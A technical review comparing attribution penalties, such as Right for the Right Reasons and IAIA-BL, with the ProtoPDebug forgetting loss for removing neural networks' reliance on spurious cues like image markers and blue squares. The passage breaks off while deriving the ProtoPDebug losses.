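# Forgetting losses for removing a network's reliance on a concept, compared with attribution penalties

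## How a network comes to rely on an unwanted cue

A neural network that classifies images learns its rule from labelled examples, and that rule can come to depend on something in the images that is irrelevant to the task. Two families of methods try to correct this by adding a term to the training loss. An attribution penalty grows when an explanation of the network's prediction highlights parts of the input that a person has marked irrelevant. A forgetting loss grows when the network still responds to a concept that a person has forbidden.

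*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example of the fault that forgetting losses and attribution penalties both address. A network learns to name bird species from photographs, and every training photograph of one species, the Crested Auklet, has a blue square on it. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is the same however the network arrives at $p$. A detector for blue squares separates auklets from all other birds in these photographs without error, and it is presumably easier to learn than a detector for the auklets themselves, whose appearance changes as they turn their heads and fold their wings.

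Once the network has learned to detect the square, training does little to add a better detector. The derivative of $-\log p$ with respect to the correct class's score is $p - 1$, so when the square alone has raised $p$ to 0.99, the training signal for learning the beak is about a hundredth of what it was when $p$ was near zero. This fits Bontempelli and colleagues' description of networks trained with a strong cue of this kind, which rely chiefly on the part that detects the cue and learn other parts of low quality.

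The network then misses auklets that have no square and labels other birds as auklets when they have one. Held-out photographs from the same collection don't reveal these mistakes, because the square goes with the auklet there too. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "shortcuts" for such rules, which do well on standard benchmarks but fail when conditions change. In their toy example, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons always appear in the other two corners. A small fully connected network learned to classify the images by location, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer went with shape. Shape, location and even the number of white pixels all sort the training images correctly, so nothing in the data distinguished the intended rule from the others. Collecting more data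 does not solve this by itself, since very large datasets have systematic biases too.

### Chest X-rays and their markings

Unwanted cues arose by accident in the X-ray collections that researchers used in 2020 to build COVID-19 detectors. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of training set used for several published detectors. The positive images came from a repository of 408 X-rays, which its curators had collected from figures in scientific papers and other web sources. The negatives came from an archive of 112,120 X-rays from a single hospital in the United States. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

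The resulting networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The same drop appeared in smaller networks and in networks trained on the Spanish images, where both classes came from one region, and then tested on the first collection.

DeGrave and colleagues computed attribution maps, which score how much each pixel mattered to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the laterality markers, which are small labels on an X-ray that show which side of the body is which. The researchers then tested the markers by swapping them between one positive and one negative image. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. If the logarithms are natural, the second change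 multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Based on their reported significance values, none of these swaps produced a larger fall and only about four produced a larger rise. The shifts come from one pair of images, so their sizes should not be taken as typical, but they are hard to explain unless the network was using the markers.

Their broader conclusion, that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease, is more of an inference. Half of the performance disappeared in new hospitals, and an unknown part of the rest may come from cues that carry over between hospitals, such as how the patient was standing. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later reported telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset from the computer science community, but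 none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The result doesn't cover other cues. On harm to patients, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) quoted DeGrave's view that clinical use of these models was "rare or nonexistent".

### Cue, concept and reliance

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticizes the field's loose use of "shortcut" and "spurious correlation". "Confounder" is also used loosely. That paper's taxonomy defines it as a common cause of two correlated things, while Bontempelli and colleagues use it for the blue square itself.

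A *cue* is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but should not decide the prediction. Whether a feature should decide the prediction is a person's judgement about the task, which the data do not contain. The strength of the correlation does not affect whether a feature is a cue, so the blue square is a cue even though it predicts the label perfectly in training.

A *concept* is a property that people can recognise across many inputs, such as "blue square" or "bright image". Some concepts are also cues, but an auklet's beak, for this task, is not. Networks can exploit cues that nobody would recognise as concepts, such as the high-frequency patterns, almost invisible to the human eye, that Geirhos and colleagues point to. This limits every method that requires a person to name what the network should forget.

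A network *relies* on a cue if its output changes when someone adds or removes the cue and leaves everything else the same. The marker swap tests for this. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital is weaker evidence of reliance, because the new hospital differs from the old one in many ways.

Two kinds of test data help to expose reliance across a whole dataset. A *clean test set* does not contain the cue, while a *biased test set* contains it but not as a sign of the right label. A network that relies on a square to identify auklets will fail to recognise auklets without squares in a clean set. It will also label albatrosses with squares as auklets in a biased set. A clean set cannot reveal that second mistake, so it matters which kind of set produced a result. Bontempelli and colleagues put coloured squares on the training images of three bird species but not on the test images, so their test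 set is clean, whereas the test images in the stars-and-moons example are biased.

Data from another hospital are not necessarily either of these. DeGrave and colleagues found that the patient-positioning cue was predictive in both of their collections, so some of a network's accuracy on external data could come from relying on it.

### Two things that forgetting can mean

Suppose someone has corrected the bird classifier so that its predictions no longer change when a blue square appears. The classifier has forgotten the square in the sense that its output no longer depends on that concept. Forgetting in a stronger sense also requires that the internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output, no longer contain information about the concept.

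The stronger sense implies the weaker one. If adding a square leaves every activation in some layer unchanged, and all later computation runs through that layer, the output cannot change. The reverse does not hold, because the early layers may still produce different activations for images with and without squares while the last layer ignores the difference. A second classifier trained on those activations could then pick out the images with squares, and further training could make the network rely on the square again. The weaker sense is enough for the bird classifier's accuracy. Whether it is enough for other purposes depends on what happens to the network afterwards, and finding leftover information requires separate tests.

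The word "forgetting" has two other meanings in machine learning. Sha, Nunes and Haller (2024), in *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond*, distinguish selective forgetting, which is deliberate and useful, from catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier as it learns something new. Removing a cue may cause catastrophic forgetting as a side effect, because a network that unlearns the square may also stop using the beak.

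Sha and colleagues also connect selective forgetting with privacy law in Europe and California, where the aim is to remove a person's data without retraining the whole model. That kind of forgetting targets the influence of particular training examples, whereas a concept is spread over many examples and is only one part of each. In the auklet case, every training photograph of the species has a square, so removing the influence of all photographs with squares would also remove what the network learned about the species.

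### Training further with a penalty

Both families of methods can start from a network that has already learned its task and train it further, a practice known as fine-tuning. The ordinary loss stays in place, so that the network keeps classifying birds, and the method adds a penalty:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the *penalty weight*. At zero, training proceeds as before and the square stays useful. As $\lambda$ grows, training lowers the penalty further, even where this raises the ordinary loss. This trade-off arises whenever the training images still have the square, because the square helps reduce the ordinary loss on those images. If, hypothetically, dropping the square raised the ordinary loss by 0.3 and lowered the penalty by 0.01, dropping it would lower the total only if $\lambda$ were above 30. Because penalties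 differ in scale, a weight that works for one is little guide to the right weight for another.

### The part-prototype network

The forgetting loss of Bontempelli and colleagues applies to ProtoPNets, a kind of classifier whose learned parts a person can inspect. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That* (2018). Its central component is the *part-prototype*, a learned vector that represents a piece of a training image, such as a sparrow's head. The network classifies a new image in three steps.

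1. **Patches become vectors.** Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of vectors. In the bird experiments of Chen and colleagues, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 7 by 7 grid, so 49 vectors, each with 128, 256 or 512 entries. Each vector $q$ represents one patch of the image.

2. **Each patch meets each part-prototype.** The network measures the squared distance between a part-prototype $p$ and a patch vector $q$ and converts it into a similarity. One common choice is the exponential activation

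$$\mathrm{act}(p, q) = \exp\left(-\gamma \lVert p - q \rVert^2\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number that sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The activation is 1 when the vectors coincide. With $\gamma = 1$, it is about 0.37 at a squared distance of 1 and about 0.02 at a squared distance of 4. (Chen and colleagues used a logarithmic formula, which also falls as distance grows.) For each part-prototype the network keeps only the highest activation over all patches. A square therefore counts equally wherever it sits in the picture.

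3. **Similarities become class scores.** Each class has its own part-prototypes, ten per class in the original bird experiments. The score of a class is a weighted sum of all the activations, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. At the start of training, a part-prototype has weight 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class.

A small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how the blue square can change a prediction. Suppose there are two classes with two part-prototypes each, and the input is a photograph of an albatross with a blue square on it. The auklet part-prototypes have activations of 1.0 (the square) and 0.1 (a head), and the albatross part-prototypes have activations of 0.5 and 0.3. The auklet score is 1.1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7 and the albatross score is 0.8 − 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.25, so the network classifies the bird as an auklet. If removing the square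 reduces the first activation to zero, the scores become −0.3 and 0.75. The prediction changes to albatross, so the network relies on the square by the definition above.

Training adds two terms to the cross-entropy loss, each with its own weight. Let $D$ be the training set, $P^y$ the part-prototypes of class $y$, and $Q(x)$ the patch vectors of image $x$. The clustering loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{cls}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \; \min_{p \in P^y,\; q \in Q(x)} \lVert p - q \rVert^2$$

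It is small when every image has at least one patch close to a part-prototype of its own class. The separation loss looks at the part-prototypes of all the other classes and carries a minus sign:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{sep}} = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \; \min_{p \notin P^y,\; q \in Q(x)} \lVert p - q \rVert^2$$

Minimising it pushes the patches of an image away from the part-prototypes of classes to which the image does not belong.

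This stage trains the convolutional layers and the part-prototypes together while the class weights stay fixed. The next stage, *projection*, replaces each part-prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of the same class, so that every part-prototype corresponds to a piece of a real photograph. The last stage fits only the class weights.

None of these terms discourages reliance on the blue square, and most encourage it. The square varies less than the birds' heads and looks nearly the same in every auklet photograph, so a single part-prototype can sit close to a patch in all of them, which makes the clustering loss low. No other species has the square, so a part-prototype for it stays far from their patches and the separation loss is low too. Projection then fixes the part-prototype to a square from an actual photograph. Real datasets produce the same outcome even with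 less consistent cues. According to Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, early part-prototype models tended to learn pieces of background because of biases in their datasets.

Projection at least lets a person find the fault, since the offending part-prototype comes with a picture of a blue square. But Elhadri and colleagues point out that a match between patch and part-prototype does not specify whether colour, shape or texture produced it, and a rectangular patch often contains several things. A person who tries to forbid the blue square may therefore be forbidding the colour blue in general.

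## How attribution penalties work

With an attribution penalty, a person marks the pixels that the blue square covers, and training penalises the network for giving those pixels weight. The person doesn't have to decide whether the square's colour or its shape is the problem. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the loss that most later versions build on.

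### The right-for-the-right-reasons loss

The attribution map in this loss is the *input gradient*, the derivative of the network's output with respect to each element of the input. The gradient is large at a pixel if a slight change to that pixel would change the output a lot.

Suppose there are $N$ training examples with $D$ input elements each, and $K$ classes. Let $\hat{y}_{nk}$ be the probability that the network gives to class $k$ for example $n$, and let $y_{nk}$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 where a person has marked element $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 elsewhere. Write $x_{nd}$ for the value of that element, and $s_n = \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}$ for the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes. The loss is

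$$L = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,\,d} A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^{2} \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the attribution penalty, weighted by $\lambda_1$. It takes the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, keeps only the elements that the mask marks as irrelevant, and adds up their squares. The last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta_i$ small, which tends to make its output vary more smoothly with the input.

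Ross and colleagues decided against also rewarding large gradients on relevant elements, because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and they should often be small when an example lies far from the boundary between classes. An example without a mask has $A_{nd} = 0$ everywhere and adds nothing to the penalty, so a person can leave part of the training set unmarked.

$\lambda_1$ is hard to choose because the usual guide, accuracy on held-out data from the same collection, favours a network that uses the cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the penalty are roughly equal in size, which meant $\lambda_1 = 1000$ in most of their experiments. Changing this value by a factor of ten made little difference, but far larger values reduced the network to random guessing.

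### A two-input model that relies on the cue

A small logistic model shows why it matters which output the penalty differentiates. The model has one relevant input $x$ and one cue $c$, which is 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent. The weight on the cue is 4:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ax + 4c + b)}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the positive class, and its gradient with respect to the cue is $4p(1-p)$. This gradient is 1 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.04 at $p = 0.99$, and squaring reduces the smaller value to 0.0016. Yet the model still relies on the cue at $p = 0.99$, since removing it lowers the log odds by 4 and takes $p$ to 0.64. A penalty on the gradient of the probability would be very small despite this reliance.

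Ross and colleagues instead differentiate the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes. With two classes, this gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial c}\left[\log p + \log(1-p)\right] = 4(1-p) - 4p = 4(1-2p)$$

| $p$ with the cue present | $p$ after removing the cue | Squared gradient of $p$ | Squared gradient of the summed logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 10.2 |
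| 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.0016 | 15.4 |

Summing the log-probabilities gives a large penalty for confident predictions because the log-probability of the unlikely class changes steeply with the cue. The log-probability of the predicted class alone has a gradient of $4(1-p)$, which is again only 0.04 at $p = 0.99$.

Ross and colleagues also tried the predicted-class version and found it comparable, though slightly less stable. They trained their networks from scratch, so the penalty was active while predictions were still uncertain. The sum over classes should matter more when fine-tuning a network that has already learned the cue, because its predictions are confident from the start.

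The summed-log penalty can also miss the model's reliance on the cue, since it is zero at $p = 0.5$ however strong that reliance is. With any number of classes, it is zero when the network gives them all equal probability. Training can therefore lower the penalty either by shrinking the cue's weight or by making the predictions less certain. The cross-entropy term discourages less certain predictions, but a large enough $\lambda_1$ outweighs it, which is consistent with the random guessing that Ross and colleagues saw at extreme values of $\lambda_1$.

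### Results with known cues

The main experiment in *Right for the Right Reasons* adds a grey swatch of 4 by 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the swatch's shade is $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so the swatch alone identifies the digit. In the test images, the shade is random.

A network with two hidden layers scored 96% on ordinary MNIST test images. When the same network learned from images with swatches, it scored 99.6% on the training set and 55% on the test set. With the penalty and masks over the swatches, test accuracy returned to the level of ordinary MNIST. This is evidence that the penalty changed the network's behaviour as well as its attribution maps, because a network that still used the swatches' shade would have made mistakes on these test images.

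In a second experiment, the researchers joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either group of columns could predict the label. Average test accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the four iris columns from the test data. After training with masks on the iris columns, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the test data included those columns.

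The researchers also built tiny images in which two rules each predicted the label perfectly, one based on the colours of the four corner pixels and the other on three pixels in the top row. Networks trained without a penalty always learned the corner rule, and penalising attribution to the corners made them switch to the other. But over a wide range of penalty weights and numbers of masks, the networks used a mixture of both rules, so a penalty can reduce reliance on a cue without eliminating it.

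The same loss can work without any human masks. Ross and colleagues trained a network, marked the elements where its gradients were largest, and trained again with a penalty on those elements. On the digits with swatches, one round was enough to recover ordinary accuracy. By the last round the network was again relying partly on the swatches, so a person still has to choose among the resulting networks.

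### Other explanations in place of the gradient

Later methods mostly kept the form of this loss but changed the explanation it uses. Rieger, Singh and colleagues, in *Interpretations are useful* (2019), use contextual decomposition, which estimates how much a chosen group of input elements contributes to the output. Their method, CDEP, penalises the contribution of a group that a person has marked. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021), a later overview, stresses that this also allows penalties on interactions between features, such as two words that matter only when they occur together.

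Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, multiply the input gradient by a second score:

$$\lambda \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(A_{nd}\; I^{\mathrm{IF}}_{nd}\; I^{\mathrm{IG}}_{nd}\right)^2$$

The factor $I^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the gradient of the summed log-probabilities from the earlier loss. The factor $I^{\mathrm{IF}}$ comes from influence functions, which estimate how a fitted model would change if its training data changed. Here, $I^{\mathrm{IF}}$ approximates how strongly a change to one element of a training example would alter the network's parameters. On the digits with swatches, this penalty raised test accuracy in fewer passes through the data than the plain gradient penalty did, but it took 9 minutes of computing instead of 7.

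Shao and colleagues also checked which rule their networks had learned on the tiny coloured images, judging each network by the same kind of map that its training had constrained. This check cannot detect reliance that the map misses, so the accuracy on digits with random swatches is better evidence.

### The IAIA-BL loss for part-prototype networks

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to part-prototype networks. Its network classifies the margin of a mass in a breast X-ray as circumscribed (clearly bounded), indistinct or spiculated (spiky). A plain ProtoPNet reached high validation accuracy on this task while using medically irrelevant parts of the image.

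The similarities between a part-prototype $p_j$ and the image's 14 by 14 patches form a similarity map $S_j(x)$. The new term penalises activation in the wrong places on this map:

$$\mathrm{FineLoss} = \sum_{i \in D'}\left(\sum_{j:\,\mathrm{class}(p_j)=y_i}\left\lVert m_i \odot \mathrm{Up}(S_j(x_i))\right\rVert_2 \;+ \sum_{j:\,\mathrm{class}(p_j)\neq y_i}\left\lVert S_j(x_i)\right\rVert_2\right)$$

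The set $D'$ contains the images that a radiologist has marked. The mask $m_i$ is 1 at every pixel outside the area the radiologist marked as relevant. The function $\mathrm{Up}$ enlarges the similarity map to the size of the image, and $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the enlarged map element by element.

A part-prototype of the correct class adds to the loss only where it activates outside the marked area, while one of another class does so wherever it activates. Suppose a map has the value 2 inside the marked area, 1.5 outside it and 0 elsewhere. Ignoring the enlargement, the term is 1.5 for a part-prototype of the correct class and $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5$ for any other. Barnett and colleagues add the term to the cross-entropy, clustering and separation losses. They had detailed markings for only 30 images and used rougher outlines of the lesion for others.

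This map is more directly connected to the prediction than an input gradient is, because the network computes its class scores from the similarities on the map. However, the map still doesn't show exactly which parts of the image the network relies on. Each patch vector comes out of many convolutional layers and draws on a wider area of the image than the patch itself, so an activation inside the lesion can depend on tissue around it.

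The maps improved a great deal. Barnett and colleagues measured what share of the most strongly activated 5% of pixels lay inside the lesion. It was 0.94 for IAIA-BL and 0.51 for the plain ProtoPNet. For the finer markings of the margin, the shares were 0.41 and 0.24.

Classification improved less clearly. The average area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one, was 0.951 for IAIA-BL and 0.911 for ProtoPNet, but there were only 78 test images and the confidence intervals overlap. IAIA-BL also averages the nine most similar patches, while ProtoPNet uses only the most similar one, so the penalty may not be responsible for the difference.

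The share of activation inside the lesion is close to what the penalty trains the network to increase, so it is weak evidence of what the network relies on. Barnett and colleagues did not test reliance by adding or removing a cue and measuring the change in the output. They suggest that the method could also be used on datasets with known confounders.

### Why a flat gradient can leave reliance in place

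The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to an input, but a cue such as a blue square is either present in a photograph or absent. Suppose the output depends on a cue $c$ through $f(c) = 3c^2 - 2c^3$, and every training example has $c = 0$ or $c = 1$. The slope is $6c(1-c)$, which is zero at both values. The gradient penalty is therefore zero on all the training data, even though adding the cue changes the output from 0 to 1.

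Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, studied this problem for Gaussian-process regression, which fits a function to data under an assumption about how smooth the function is. They required the fitted function to have zero gradient with respect to the cue at every training point, then derived a lower bound on how much the output can still change when the cue changes. The bound shrinks only as the assumed function becomes smoother. But in a neural network, smoothness usually applies to all inputs, so it can also prevent the network from fitting the relevant ones.

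The theorem does not cover neural networks, so Heo and colleagues also trained a three-layer network on two-dimensional points. With the gradient penalty alone, the cue had no local effect on the boundary between the classes at each training point, but the boundary curved between those points. Adding a strong penalty on the size of the parameters straightened it.

Their alternative uses the same masks but trains on altered inputs:

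$$\min_\theta \sum_n \left\{ \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n), y_n\big)\right\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss and $m_n$ marks the irrelevant elements. Training searches for the change to those elements, of at most $\kappa$ each, that raises the loss most, and teaches the network to classify the altered input correctly. This penalises a change in behaviour directly, without an attribution map. The search becomes unreliable when there are many irrelevant elements, so Heo and colleagues also combined this method with the gradient penalty.

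The researchers tested the methods on four image tasks with known cues. In the digit task, a coloured patch that revealed the label filled half of each training image and was misleading at test time. In the plant task, networks had to recognise diseased leaves after the researchers replaced the laboratory background with a constant colour. In the skin task, half of the harmless lesions appeared beside a coloured patch. For these three tasks, the table gives each network's percentage accuracy on the group of test images it classified worst.

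| Training method | Digits | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Worst-case changes to masked elements | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Worst-case changes and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The fourth task used photographs from six classes of ImageNet, a large image collection. The researchers scored networks higher when they depended less on irrelevant regions. The score rose from 47.9 with the ordinary loss to 52.5 with the gradient penalty and 65.0 with both methods combined. By these measures, the gradient penalty helped on every task, but on the digits it fell far short of the full recovery that Ross and colleagues had found with a small swatch.

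Heo and colleagues' measurements of the gradients on the digits suggest why. They compared the gradient penalty with a version of perturbation training that bounds the effect of all allowed changes. The median gradient over the misleading half of the image was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with the perturbation method. The penalty's median was about 3,000 times smaller, yet the two networks had similar accuracy. The penalty had also shrunk the gradients on the digit. The ratio of the gradient in the misleading half to the gradient in the digit's half was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with the perturbation method.

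*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) keeps the attribution penalty but applies it throughout a region around each training point to address the gaps between points. The paper reports that this method outperformed earlier ones on all its datasets and worked with masks on only 20% of the examples.

### Accuracy that improves with the wrong masks

A rise in test accuracy is better evidence than a clean map, but it can have another cause. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examines networks that answer questions about pictures. These networks often guess from the wording of the question, because some answers are common for some kinds of question. The VQA-CPv2 test set has a different distribution of answers from its training set, so this guessing fails.

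Two methods, HINT and SCR, try to correct the guessing by making gradients larger on the image regions that people consider important than on other regions. Both seemed to work, raising test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% with HINT and 49.1% with SCR.

Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the human importance scores inverted, so that the methods favoured the irrelevant regions. HINT scored 48.0% and SCR 49.2%. Random importance scores gave 48.1% and 49.1%, and the results hardly changed when the researchers drew new random scores on every pass through the data. The differences between the correct, inverted and random versions were not statistically significant.

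All versions lowered accuracy on the training set, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods helped by disrupting what the networks had learned about common answers. To test this, they replaced the importance scores with a loss that pushed the score of every answer, correct or not, towards zero. This loss gave 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training data.

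The correct scores improved the maps somewhat. But when HINT and SCR gave correct answers, the region with the largest gradient was outside the three most relevant regions in 70% and 80% of cases, respectively.

These results do not apply directly to the digits with swatches, where the mask covers the cue itself. In question answering, the cue is in the question, but the importance scores apply to the picture. The same control still works for the digits. If random masks raise accuracy as much as correct ones, the information in the masks did not cause the improvement.

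Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defend such methods. They argue that the usual image representations often lack the information needed to answer the question, and they report much larger benefits after correcting for this. The missing information could explain the random-score result, since directing a network to the right region cannot help if the features for that region do not describe the right object. But their argument does not show that the original accuracy gains came from the networks starting to use the picture properly.

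### Maps that change while others stay the same

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested whether a penalty on one attribution map also changes others. They trained a transformer to classify the sentiment of film reviews and penalised differences between an attribution map and the words that people had marked as reasons for the label. The first map was top-layer attention, the weights with which the transformer's last layer combines information from different words.

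The researchers measured agreement as the chance, in per cent, that the map ranks a marked word above an unmarked one. Agreement for top-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6. It barely changed for two maps that take in the whole network. Input times gradient went from 50.7 to 50.6, and DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the layers to the classification, went from 58.5 to 58.4. A third whole-network method, ALTI, rose modestly from 59.0 to 64.5. A layer-by-layer comparison showed that only the top layer had changed. The lower layers have already mixed information from different words before it reaches the top layer, so attention there can concentrate on the marked positions while the prediction still depends on other words.

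Accuracy on reviews from other sources nevertheless improved a little. On one collection of film reviews, the average F1 score over 15 runs, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 91.0 to 93.1. Someone who looked only at the penalised map and the accuracy would probably have concluded that the network now relied on the marked words.

Ferreira and colleagues then forced the penalty close to its lowest achievable value. With top-layer attention, the other maps still hardly changed. With attention rollout, which combines attention across all layers, they did change, and agreement for one form of DecompX rose from 57.5 to 81.3. But the F1 score fell to 89.6 on the same film reviews and also fell on the other test sets. The networks that seemed to rely most on the marked words did not generalise best.

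The study tested one network on one task, and it inferred reliance from other attribution maps without adding or removing words. It also trained the network to stop using unmarked words in reviews, which may be legitimate evidence of sentiment. Ignoring those words can therefore lower accuracy, unlike ignoring a swatch in the corner of a digit image.

### Recent results for transformers

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) tested attention penalties on 14 text tasks with four transformers. The penalty raised average performance on 6 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo, or 27 of the 56 task-model combinations. This is about what we would expect if the penalty had no consistent effect. With three runs per combination, some of the gains and losses are probably noise. The penalty also did not reliably make predictions more stable between runs.

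For images, *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) steers the attribution maps of vision transformers towards relevant concepts, and it presents vision-language models as an alternative to hand-drawn masks. It computes the maps with AttnLRP, which traces relevance back through the transformer. Ferreira and colleagues' results support using AttnLRP rather than top-layer attention, because a map that covers the whole network is harder to correct by changing one layer.

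Tests with cues of known strength can show whether such a correction changes the network's behaviour. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) sets up such tests for a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The training images contain cues that go with the label at strengths of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, and the masks mark the object to classify. In the evaluation images, the cues are assigned at random, so a network that still relies on them loses accuracy even if its attribution maps look good.

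## How the forgetting loss works in prototype networks

ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli and colleagues developed for part-prototype networks, stores a picture of the blue square and penalises part-prototypes that respond to it. It stores a picture because a mask over the square in one auklet photograph doesn't carry over to the next, where the square may be in a different place. The method depends on the structure of these networks. A ProtoPNet computes its class scores only from the activations of its part-prototypes, so a square that changes none of those activations cannot change the prediction.

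### Why deleting a part-prototype is not enough

A simpler correction is to delete the part-prototype that detects the square. But the square still predicts the label, so another part-prototype can learn it if the network trains further. Freezing the remaining part-prototypes and refitting only the class weights prevents this, but the network then depends on part-prototypes that learned little while the square was available.

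Bontempelli and colleagues give examples of both problems from bird photographs with coloured squares. In one network, both part-prototypes of a class had learned the square, so deleting them would have left the class with none. After the researchers added a term meant to keep the part-prototypes of each class apart, one still learned the square, and the other responded to something neither interpretable nor useful for classification. They don't report how often each outcome occurred, but nothing in the standard ProtoPNet losses prevents either one.

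They make the same criticism of iProto-TREX, a part-prototype network for text. It lets a person remove or replace part-prototypes, but it has no loss to stop the network from learning the same cue again. *Concept bottleneck models*, which predict a set of named concepts and then predict the label from those, face a similar problem. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* removes unwanted concepts and then retrains the model, using the person's feedback to create extra labels for individual training examples.

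### The debugging loop

ProtoPDebug starts from a trained ProtoPNet and its training set. Each round has four steps.

1. For each part-prototype, the program retrieves the training images on which it activates most and highlights where it activates. Bontempelli and colleagues used five images per part-prototype for birds and ten for X-rays.
2. The user rejects an activation that falls on a cue, approves one that falls on something especially useful, or moves on.
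3. The program cuts out the part of the image that holds 95% of the activation, using several boxes if the activation falls in separate areas. Rejected cut-outs go into the forbidden set and approved ones into a second set.
4. Once the user has gone through all the part-prototypes, the program fine-tunes the network with the losses described below.

The loop ends when the user finds no more cues. Both sets carry over from round to round, so a cue the user rejected in the first round still counts in the third.

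The user can forbid a patch for one class or for all of them. Snow, for example, may be a sensible sign of the class "winter" but not of "wolf". An image artifact is irrelevant to every class, so its patch belongs in every class's forbidden set.

The 95% rule works well when the activation is concentrated on the square. If the activation is spread thinly over the photograph, a box that holds 95% of it may also contain much of the bird. Bontempelli and colleagues used a different rule for the patches they showed to lay users, keeping the most activated 5% of pixels and discarding patches smaller than 200 pixels. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, 5% is about 2,500 pixels, or a region of 50 by 50. This rule limits how much of the bird a patch can contain, even when the activation is diffuse.

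The published code from Bontempelli and colleagues saves each cut-out as an image file named by class, part-prototype and source image. The next round of training starts from the network that the previous round produced.

The user has to wait for the network to train between rounds. Bontempelli and colleagues report 5 to 30 minutes per run on a machine with two graphics processors. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly and colleagues avoid repeated retraining by finding many equally good ProtoPNets at once, which lets users correct problems in real time.

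The loop also depends on whether the user can tell what a part-prototype responds to. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* applies this kind of inspection to concept bottleneck models. It ties each concept to image parts, so that a person can use those parts to check and correct what the concept means.

### From a constraint to two losses

The user wants the network to stop responding to the forbidden patches but otherwise to change as little as possible. Let $\theta$ be the network's old parameters and $\theta'$ the new ones. Bontempelli and colleagues first write the aim as a constrained problem:

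$$\min_{\theta'} \; d(\theta', \theta)^2 \quad \text{subject to } \theta' \text{ being consistent with the forbidden set}$$

"Consistent" means that the new part-prototypes activate little or not at all on the forbidden patches. The distance $d$ has three parts:

$$d(\theta,\theta')^2 = \lVert\phi-\phi'\rVert^2 + \min_{\pi}\sum_{j}\lVert p_j-p'_{\pi(j)}\rVert^2 + \lVert w-w'\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the convolutional layers, $p_j$ for the part-prototypes and $w$ for the class weights. The reordering $\pi$ matches each old part-prototype with a new one, because the order of the part-prototypes doesn't matter.

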